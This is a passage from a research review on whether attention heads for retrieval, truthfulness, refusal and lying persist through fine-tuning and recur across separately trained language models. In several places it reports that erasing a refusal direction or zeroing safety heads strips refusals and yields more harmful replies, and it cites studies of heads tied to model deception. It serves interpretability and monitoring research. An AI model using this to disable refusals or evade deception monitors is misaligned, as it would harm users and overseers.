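Pretraining alone can't explain refusal, because a base model answers most harmful requests. The hybrid has the same attention weights as the base model, so its extra refusals must come from its other weights, probably those in the MLPs. A base model could already have heads that carry information about weapons or fraud to the end of a prompt, because this helps to predict text. Safety training might then teach later MLPs to turn that information into a refusal. The same heads would count as safety heads in the aligned model even though safety training had barely changed them.

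The result would be more convincing with a different measure of safety. The researchers' test counts short or repetitive replies as harmless, so a hybrid that wrote gibberish would look safe. It would also help to test the reverse exchange, in which the base model receives the aligned model's attention weights. If the base model refused no more often than before, that would confirm that the important changes are outside the attention weights.

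*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared directions in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B with those in two of its fine-tuned versions. The base model's truth probe worked about as well on the fine-tuned models as their own probes did, differing by less than four percentage points on six datasets. The refusal direction didn't carry over as well. Erasing the Instruct model's own direction lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but erasing the base model's direction lowered them only to 95%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave the representation of truth mostly unchanged and to build much of the refusal mechanism, though the heads that supply that mechanism with information could still come from the base model.

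### How little fine-tuning changes the weights

The simplest explanation for these results is that fine-tuning hardly alters the heads. Choi and colleagues measured how much the attention weights of two models differ. Averaged over layers and heads, the difference was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants and about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. The weights therefore barely changed within the Vicuna lineage, although the Mistral figure would be large even if Mistral had the same heads as Vicuna in a different order.

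Choi and colleagues go further and argue that truthful heads survive because they are in the layers that change least. Most of the change was in the early layers, and 16 of the top 20 truthful heads in LLaVA-1.5 were in layers 10 to 31. But those layers contain 69% of the model's heads, so about 14 of 20 randomly chosen heads would also be there. This is very weak evidence that truthful heads are concentrated in the layers that change least.

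Other researchers rely on the stability of attention weights to detect copied models. Without using any text, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the attention weights spread around their average in each layer, then compares the layer-by-layer pattern between models. According to the summary in *modelDNA* (2026), the correlation is above 0.9 for models derived from one another and roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. *AttnDiff* (2026) fingerprints a model's behaviour by changing one word so that a prompt contradicts itself, then recording how the model's attention shifts. The shift is stable within a lineage and differs between unrelated models.

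If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, almost any property of a head may survive it. To show that truthfulness is preserved especially well, a study would need to score the same heads on something unrelated, such as how well they distinguish texts about sport, and find a lower correlation between the base model and its descendant. Comparing descendants with different amounts of further training would also help. If the correlation for truthfulness stayed high even where the weights had changed a lot, small weight changes could not explain it.

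### Testing the base model's heads inside a descendant

A correlation shows that two models have similar scores, but an intervention can show whether the fine-tuned model still uses the same heads. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used interventions to test this on a simple retrieval task. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and the model has to say what one box contains.

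In the original LLaMA-7B, the researchers found 72 heads that could do the task without the others. When they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, accuracy was 66%. They then kept the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from it, without searching again.

| Model | Further training | All heads | Only the base model's 72 heads | Random heads, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
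| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, limited update | 82% | 73% | 1% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full update | 82% | 72% | 1% |

The 72 heads recover 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. In the two arithmetic models, these heads alone are more accurate than the whole base model, so fine-tuning must have improved either the heads or the information that reaches them. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into LLaMA-7B also improved its answers. A new search in the arithmetic models found about 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. Nobody appears to have run an equally thorough test for truthful or safety heads.

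The extra heads in those models suggest that fine-tuned models often add heads to the ones they inherit from their base model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for heads that help represent a prompt's task. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the base and instruction-tuned versions had largely the same task heads, with comparable causal effects, but the instruction-tuned version had more of these heads for most tasks.

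Training for long reasoning seems to add the most new heads. In *Thinking Sparks!*, about two thirds of the heads that mattered to a base model on competition maths still mattered after it was trained on a stronger model's reasoning, and many new ones appeared. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions also added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 training steps. Reinforcement learning left only a small set of new heads. The researchers identified heads in the base and reasoning models using different texts, each in that model's style, so some of the new heads may reflect the change in style. Zeroing the new heads lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, from 30.0 to 26.6, but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0 to 53.3.

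Developers can also deliberately change which heads matter. Huang and colleagues tried to do this by switching off heads at random during safety training. After such training, a list of safety heads from the base model or an earlier chat version could miss many of the heads that the new model uses to refuse.

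## Whether separately trained models develop the same heads

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so layer 16, head 19 can do much the same thing in both. Between models trained from different random starting weights, the match between head numbers is arbitrary. Wu and colleagues found that copying scores correlated below 0.1 between separately pretrained models, and Choi and colleagues found much the same for truthfulness scores in Vicuna and Mistral. These correlations compare heads by number, so they could be low even if the models developed similar heads.

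### Why head numbers are arbitrary

An attention block adds the outputs of its heads to the residual stream, and the order of the heads doesn't change the sum. Suppose a layer has two heads, and model B is a copy of model A with those heads swapped, so that each head's four matrices move together.

| | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Sum | Retrieval score, head 1 | Retrieval score, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
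| Model A | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Model B | (0, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 2) | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The two models give identical answers to every prompt, but their retrieval scores have a correlation of −1. A layer of 32 independent heads can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, and the random starting weights determine which order a model ends up with. In newer models, heads that share keys and values have to stay together, which reduces the number of possible orders. Llama-3.1-8B has eight groups of four heads in each layer, which still allows more than 10¹⁵ orders per layer.

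The coordinates of a head's values are also arbitrary, because rotating the values and having the output matrix undo the rotation leaves the residual stream unchanged. Choi and colleagues therefore rotated Vicuna's probes before applying them to Mistral.

A near-zero correlation by position therefore doesn't show that one of the models lacks the function. It is still informative, because layers run in a fixed order and shuffling the heads within a layer doesn't change the layer's average score. If two models had the same heads in the same layers but in random order within each layer, the expected correlation would equal the share of the variation in scores that lies between layers. If that share were 30%, the correlation should be about 0.3. A value below 0.1 suggests either that the layers hardly differ on average or that the two models have their best heads at different depths.

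### Position, attention and function

"The same head" can mean a head at the same layer and index, one that attends to the same words, or one that does the same job. There is no reason to expect the same layer and index unless the models derive from the same base model.

Two heads that attend to the same words can have different functions, because their OV circuits may write different things. Heads can also share a function while attending to different words. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) describes a two-step form of retrieval. Suppose a prompt lists items and their prices, one per line, including "scallops:50". A "gather" head collects the item and its price at the line break, and a later "aggregate" head finds the right line break and extracts "50" from it. A head in another model might attend directly to "50". Both models would retrieve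 the price, but their heads' attention patterns would not match.

A developer who wants to reuse a monitoring method on a new model needs that model to have heads that perform the same function. These heads can be in different layers or positions, as long as the developer has the resources to search for them again.

### Training the same small model fifty times

The most direct way to test whether attention patterns recur is to train one design repeatedly, starting from different random weights. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this with 26 small designs in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. Twenty-four of them cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and two training algorithms. The other two are versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads. The researchers trained each of the 24 designs 50 times and each version of GPT-2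 five times, for a total of 1,210 models.

They gave the models 100 short texts, such as the openings of stories, recipes and computer programs. For each text, they wrote out all of a head's attention weights as one long list and compared lists by cosine similarity. The lists are comparable across models because each entry refers to a pair of tokens in the text, not to the model's internal numbers. The stability of head $h$ in model $m$ is

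$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\operatorname{mean}_p\,\cos\!\left(A^{m}_{h}(p),\,A^{n}_{j}(p)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of trained copies, $A^m_h(p)$ is the head's list for text $p$, and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of copy $n$. Suppose a head's average similarity to the four heads in one copy is 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, and its best match in a second copy scores 0.7. Its stability is then (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. Because the formula takes the best match wherever it is in the layer, the order of the heads makes no difference.

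In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In other designs too, the early and late layers were more stable than the middle ones. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched a head in the same layer, though middle-layer heads more often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

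Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, made heads more stable. Bali and colleagues tried it because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 designs with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. Adding weight decay clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLPs, and it hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Developers of large models commonly use weight decay, so heads may vary less in practice than the results without it suggest.

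Stability also fell sharply as the texts grew from 5 to 50 words, but the measure itself may cause part of this fall. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads match there. If two heads each attend to a single token at every position, and never to the same one after the first position, their similarity on a text of $T$ tokens is $1/T$, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. The score also takes the best match among 8 or more candidates, which raises it even for unrelated heads, so a stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that heads are 70% the same.

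The dip in the middle layers is similarly hard to interpret, because it may partly reflect greater specialisation there. Bali and colleagues compared the heads within each model and found that those in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while those in the middle are the most distinct. If all eight heads in a layer attend alike, each will closely match heads in any other copy, even without a particular counterpart there. Comparing each head's best match in another copy with its best match among its own neighbours would help show how much of the dip is due to specialisation.

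According to the paper, unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. The evidence is the correlation, within each layer, between a head's stability and how much zeroing it harms the model. These correlations were small and noisy, as the researchers acknowledge, and each was calculated from only 8 to 16 heads. The researchers also found that the residual stream was more consistent across copies of the model than the heads were. They used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the result makes sense if different sets of heads can add up to similar totals.

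The study's main limit is the size of its models, which had between 7 million and 124 million parameters. LLaMA-7B is more than 50 times as large as the largest of them. Nobody knows whether the instability, which grew as models went from 2 to 12 layers, continues to grow in models with 32 or 80 layers. The texts were also too short to test retrieval from long documents, none of the models had safety training, and the copies of each design learned from the same data. Models from different companies learn from different data and may differ more.

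### Retrieval heads in repeated training runs

An October 2026 study by Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, compared retrieval in models with many narrow heads and models with a few wide ones. They trained each version three times, with 0.6 billion parameters and the same total size of attention blocks. Only six of the 24 layers could attend to the whole text, and the researchers looked for retrieval heads there by function, using Wu and colleagues' copying score with a threshold of 0.1.

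| Heads per layer and width | Heads examined | Retrieval heads in each run | Average share | Long-text score in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 heads of 128 numbers | 96 | 9, 6, 6 | 7% | 25.5, 40.1, 28.2 |
| 8 heads of 256 numbers | 48 | 7, 9, 9 | 17% | 38.0, 37.1, 31.3 |
| 4 heads of 512 numbers | 24 | 9, 4, 6 | 26% | 40.8, 47.3, 35.6 |

Retrieval heads appeared in all nine runs, which is good evidence that they don't depend on a particular random initialization. Their number stayed about the same when the models had a quarter as many heads in total. So the proportion of heads found to copy from the prompt, about one in twenty, probably results from the head widths developers happen to use.

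The number of retrieval heads is a poor measure of how well a model retrieves. At every width, the run with the best long-text score had the fewest retrieval heads or tied for the fewest. Models with the widest heads scored best on average. They also scored best at 3 billion parameters (50.9, against 35.9 for the narrowest), although Tokui and colleagues trained only one model of each width at that size. Widening the queries and keys helped more than widening the values, which suggests that narrow heads have more trouble finding the right position than passing on the information there. Heads with this behaviour recurred across models, but the study didn't ablate them, so it doesn't show whether the models depend on them equally.

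### Retrieval across model families

Tests on published models cover more variety because developers pretrained them on different data. Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in four separately pretrained base models. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* uses a much looser threshold of 0.01 on three newer models and finds retrieval heads in all of them: 203 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B, 183 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 212 of 1,024 in Microsoft's Phi-3.5.

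These totals include any head that passed in at least one of five languages. Between 42% and 58% of the heads passed in all five. In Phi-3.5, 20% passed only in English, compared with 5–7% in the other two models, so model families can all have retrieval heads but differ in what share are specific to English. The researchers masked 25 heads in two of the models. On a set of exam questions in five languages, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 29.3% to 12.1% with its top retrieval heads masked and to 25.5% with random heads masked. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 36.6% to 28.8% and 36.1%, respectively.

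The best scoring method also varies by model family. On one test, copying scores found more important heads than LOCOS did in the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models.

Bick and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether a few heads are enough. They zeroed each head of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn and ranked the heads by how much accuracy fell on an artificial task of looking up values in a list. They kept the top heads, replaced the others with recurrent components (which compress the text so far into a fixed-size summary), and trained each new model to imitate the original. The table shows each new model's average score as a share of the original's.

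| Attention heads kept | Llama, retrieval-heavy tasks | Qwen, retrieval-heavy tasks | Llama, knowledge tasks | Qwen, knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 52% | 101% | 99% |
| 5 | 88% | 90% | 100% | 99% |
| 10 | 95% | 96% | 101% | 99% |
| 20 | 96% | 97% | 102% | 99% |

Ten heads are 2% of the Llama model's 512 and 3% of the Qwen model's 336. The two models come from different companies and have different numbers of layers, but their results are almost the same. The table shows that ten heads are enough for retrieval when the rest of the model can adapt. It doesn't show that ten heads did nearly all the retrieval in the original models, because the training could have taught the remaining heads to do more than they did before.

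The top 20 heads in the Llama model were all in the first 12 of its 16 layers. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead found that the important retrieval heads in Qwen3-1.7B were concentrated in the deeper layers. This difference may come from the methods rather than the models. *HydraHead* measured how much each head contributed to the score of the right answer, which favours heads near the output, while zeroing a head also reveals early heads that prepare information for later ones. Comparisons of depth between model families mean little unless the researchers use the same method.

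### Models that combine attention with recurrent layers

Recurrent layers offer a different kind of test because they could in principle take over retrieval from attention. Such a layer keeps a state $s_t$, a list of numbers that it updates with each new token:

$$s_t = F_t\,s_{t-1} + G_t\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input, the matrix $F_t$ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, and the matrix $G_t$ determines what the new token adds. The layer then computes its output from the updated state and the current input. The state is the same size after 100,000 tokens as after ten, which saves memory but makes it hard to preserve every detail. Many newer models are hybrids that combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers.

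Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention in three hybrid models: Google's RecurrentGemma-2B and RecurrentGemma-9B, and AI21's Jamba-Mini-1.6. Jamba is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs, so it uses 12 billion of its 51 billion parameters for each token. Only four of its 32 layers contain attention, and each of those four has 32 heads.

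Without attention, all three models failed the needle-in-a-haystack test completely. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, which can help purely recurrent models, made no difference. Jamba still retained much of its basic language ability after the ablation, losing only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks. But it lost about 42 points on MMLU, so attention was contributing more than copying from long texts.

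The researchers then kept only the heads with the most concentrated attention in each layer. According to the abstract, 15% of the heads are enough for nearly perfect retrieval. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the Jamba results, in which accuracy starts to decline below 27 of the 32 heads per layer and collapses at about six. The method also keeps choosing heads anew as the model runs, so it doesn't identify a fixed set of retrieval heads.

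Another experiment in RecurrentGemma-2B changed where the heads could attend as the model wrote its answer. The unmodified model scored 50.3%. The score rose to 85.7% when the heads could attend only to the needle, and fell to 3.7% when they could attend to everything else. Giving all the words of the needle equal weight also reduced the score to 3.7%. The heads therefore have to find the needle and pick out the right word within it.

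*Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) shows that retrieval in hybrids doesn't always depend exclusively on attention. Michalak and Abreu had concluded that it does, but their ablations support this only for the three models they tested. Shen, Chen and colleagues trained tiny hybrids with two attention layers and two layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a newer recurrent design that models such as Kimi K3 use. Despite its name, it has no attention weights of the ordinary kind. The models had to copy five random digits after a gap of either 64 or 8,192 spaces.

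The researchers tested which layers retrieved the digits by taking a layer's output from a prompt with a different digit, inserting it at the last position, and measuring how far the correct digit's lead over the other digit fell. The recurrent layers did most of the retrieval, even across the long gap. When the researchers froze the recurrent layers' weights during training, the attention layers quickly became better at retrieving, and the training signal reaching them eventually grew to about ten times its normal size.

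Shen and colleagues explain this as competition between layers. Once some layers can produce the right answer, the model makes fewer errors, so training does little to teach the other layers the same thing. The recurrent layers learn first because they initially favour nearby information, which makes short gaps easy for them. Attention did more of the retrieval when most of the training examples had the long gap. If the researchers froze the recurrent layers before step 125 and later unfroze them, attention still did more of the retrieval, but if the freeze began later, the recurrent layers again did more once they were unfrozen.

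These hybrids had only 3.6 million parameters and learned one artificial task. Freezing the recurrent layers early in ordinary language training also improved retrieval in models with up to 1 billion parameters, so the competition probably occurs in these larger models too. That improvement doesn't show which layers perform retrieval in a large hybrid such as Kimi K3. If the recurrent layers perform it, a search for retrieval heads would miss them, even though the model retrieves well.

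Competition might also help explain the results in ordinary transformers. If many heads can learn to copy, and the first to do so make the rest less likely to, every training run should produce a few copying heads, but in different places. Shen and colleagues didn't test this.

### Evidence heads in newer attention designs

*QRAE* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, November 2026), a paper on AI agents that search the web, covers the widest range of recent architectures. Tan, Qiu and colleagues looked for heads that attend from the end of a question to the answer in retrieved text. They examined five open models with 4 to 92 billion parameters and kept the top two to five heads in each. The models had no head positions in common. In DeepDiver-7B, the heads were layer 18, head 22 and layer 17, head 0, while in WebSeer-14B they were layer 36, head 21 and layer 47, head 33.

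Scores based on these heads' attention separated sets of five search results that contained evidence from sets that did not, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.93, depending on the model. Two random heads in DeepDiver-7B had an AUROC of only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. This is better evidence than the heads' high ranking, which proves nothing by itself because some heads must rank highest in any model. The heads also remained near the top of the ranking on two other question sets.

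One of the five models, OpenResearcher-30B, is a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers. Its selected heads are all in the attention layers, but this was inevitable because the recurrent layers have no attention weights to rank. The 92-billion-parameter model, OpenPangu-2.0-Flash, uses sparse attention, in which a small auxiliary component first chooses the tokens that the main heads can attend to. Its selected heads were among the main ones, which is more informative than the hybrid's result because the auxiliary component also has heads.

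Increasing the selected heads' attention to the passage with the evidence raised the success rate on a set of tasks from 11% to 19%. The heads can therefore influence the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that a model fails without them.

### How the evidence for other behaviours compares

Other kinds of head have been studied in fewer architectures, and the results are less consistent. The table lists the most informative studies on whether separately trained models develop heads with the same function.

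| Behaviour | Study | Models tested | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Wu and colleagues | Four base models, 6–14 billion parameters, and seven variants | Copying score; ablation in three models | 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1; removing them did more harm than removing random heads |
| Retrieval | Bick and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ablation, then replacing the other heads | Ten heads preserved 95–96% of performance |
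| Retrieval | Michalak and Abreu | Three hybrids | Removing all attention | Retrieval fell to 0% in all three |
| Truthfulness | Yin, Ye and Durrett | Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B, Llama 2-13B | Trained edits | Selected heads clearly beat random ones only in Llama 2-7B |
| Truthfulness | Wang and Veitch | Alpaca-7B | Trained edits | Random heads often did as well |
| Lying | Pandey | Twelve models, 1.5–72 billion parameters | Response to errors; ablation in some models | Similar rankings for lying and sycophancy in all twelve; ablation had opposite effects in two |
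| Lying | Merrill and Srivastava | Four reasoning models | Patching | Heads found in a card game also affected deception in other situations |
| Refusal | Huang and colleagues | Two Llama and two Qwen models | Zeroing heads | More harmful replies; no random heads for comparison in the main experiments |
| Refusal | Chu and colleagues | Six chat models | Patching from detection heads to refusal heads | A clear effect in five models and little in Llama-3 |

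The study of lying covers twelve models, but it mainly ranks heads by how they respond to errors. The opposite ablation results suggest that such heads don't affect behaviour the same way in every model. The patching experiments on four reasoning models come closer to testing what heads do, and they found influential heads in all four.

Nearly all the careful tests of truthfulness heads used Llama models or their descendants, and random heads often worked about as well as the selected ones. If a method can't show that particular heads matter in one model, similar probe scores in another model provide little evidence that both developed the same heads.

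Refusal is harder to compare because it depends on safety training as well as pretraining. Each developer uses its own examples of what to refuse, so even two chat models built on the same base model could rely on different heads. The studies also score and alter heads in different ways, so they can't show how much of the difference between Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes from the models themselves.

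Tokui and colleagues trained the same model several times from scratch to study retrieval, but none of these studies of truthfulness, lying or refusal did so. That would be expensive for a capable chat model but feasible at around 1 billion parameters. If researchers gave every copy the same safety training, they could measure how much the number and effect of refusal heads vary by chance. They could then use that variation as a baseline for interpreting differences between companies' models.

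Most of the ablations used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Above that size, Campbell and colleagues patched lying heads in Llama 2-70B-chat, and Pandey found no clear effect from ablating shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The largest model in the retrieval studies is the 92-billion-parameter OpenPangu, but nobody ablated its heads. None of this work covers the largest open models, which have trillions of parameters according to Shen and colleagues.

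Luger and colleagues examined a few heads in a closed model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but didn't look for truthful or safety heads. The studies include one open-weight model from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B, and several of Google's Gemma models, but not OpenAI's closed GPT models, Google's Gemini or newer versions of Claude. Testing heads requires access to a model's activations, so only the developers, or researchers they give access to, could find out whether those models contain similar heads.
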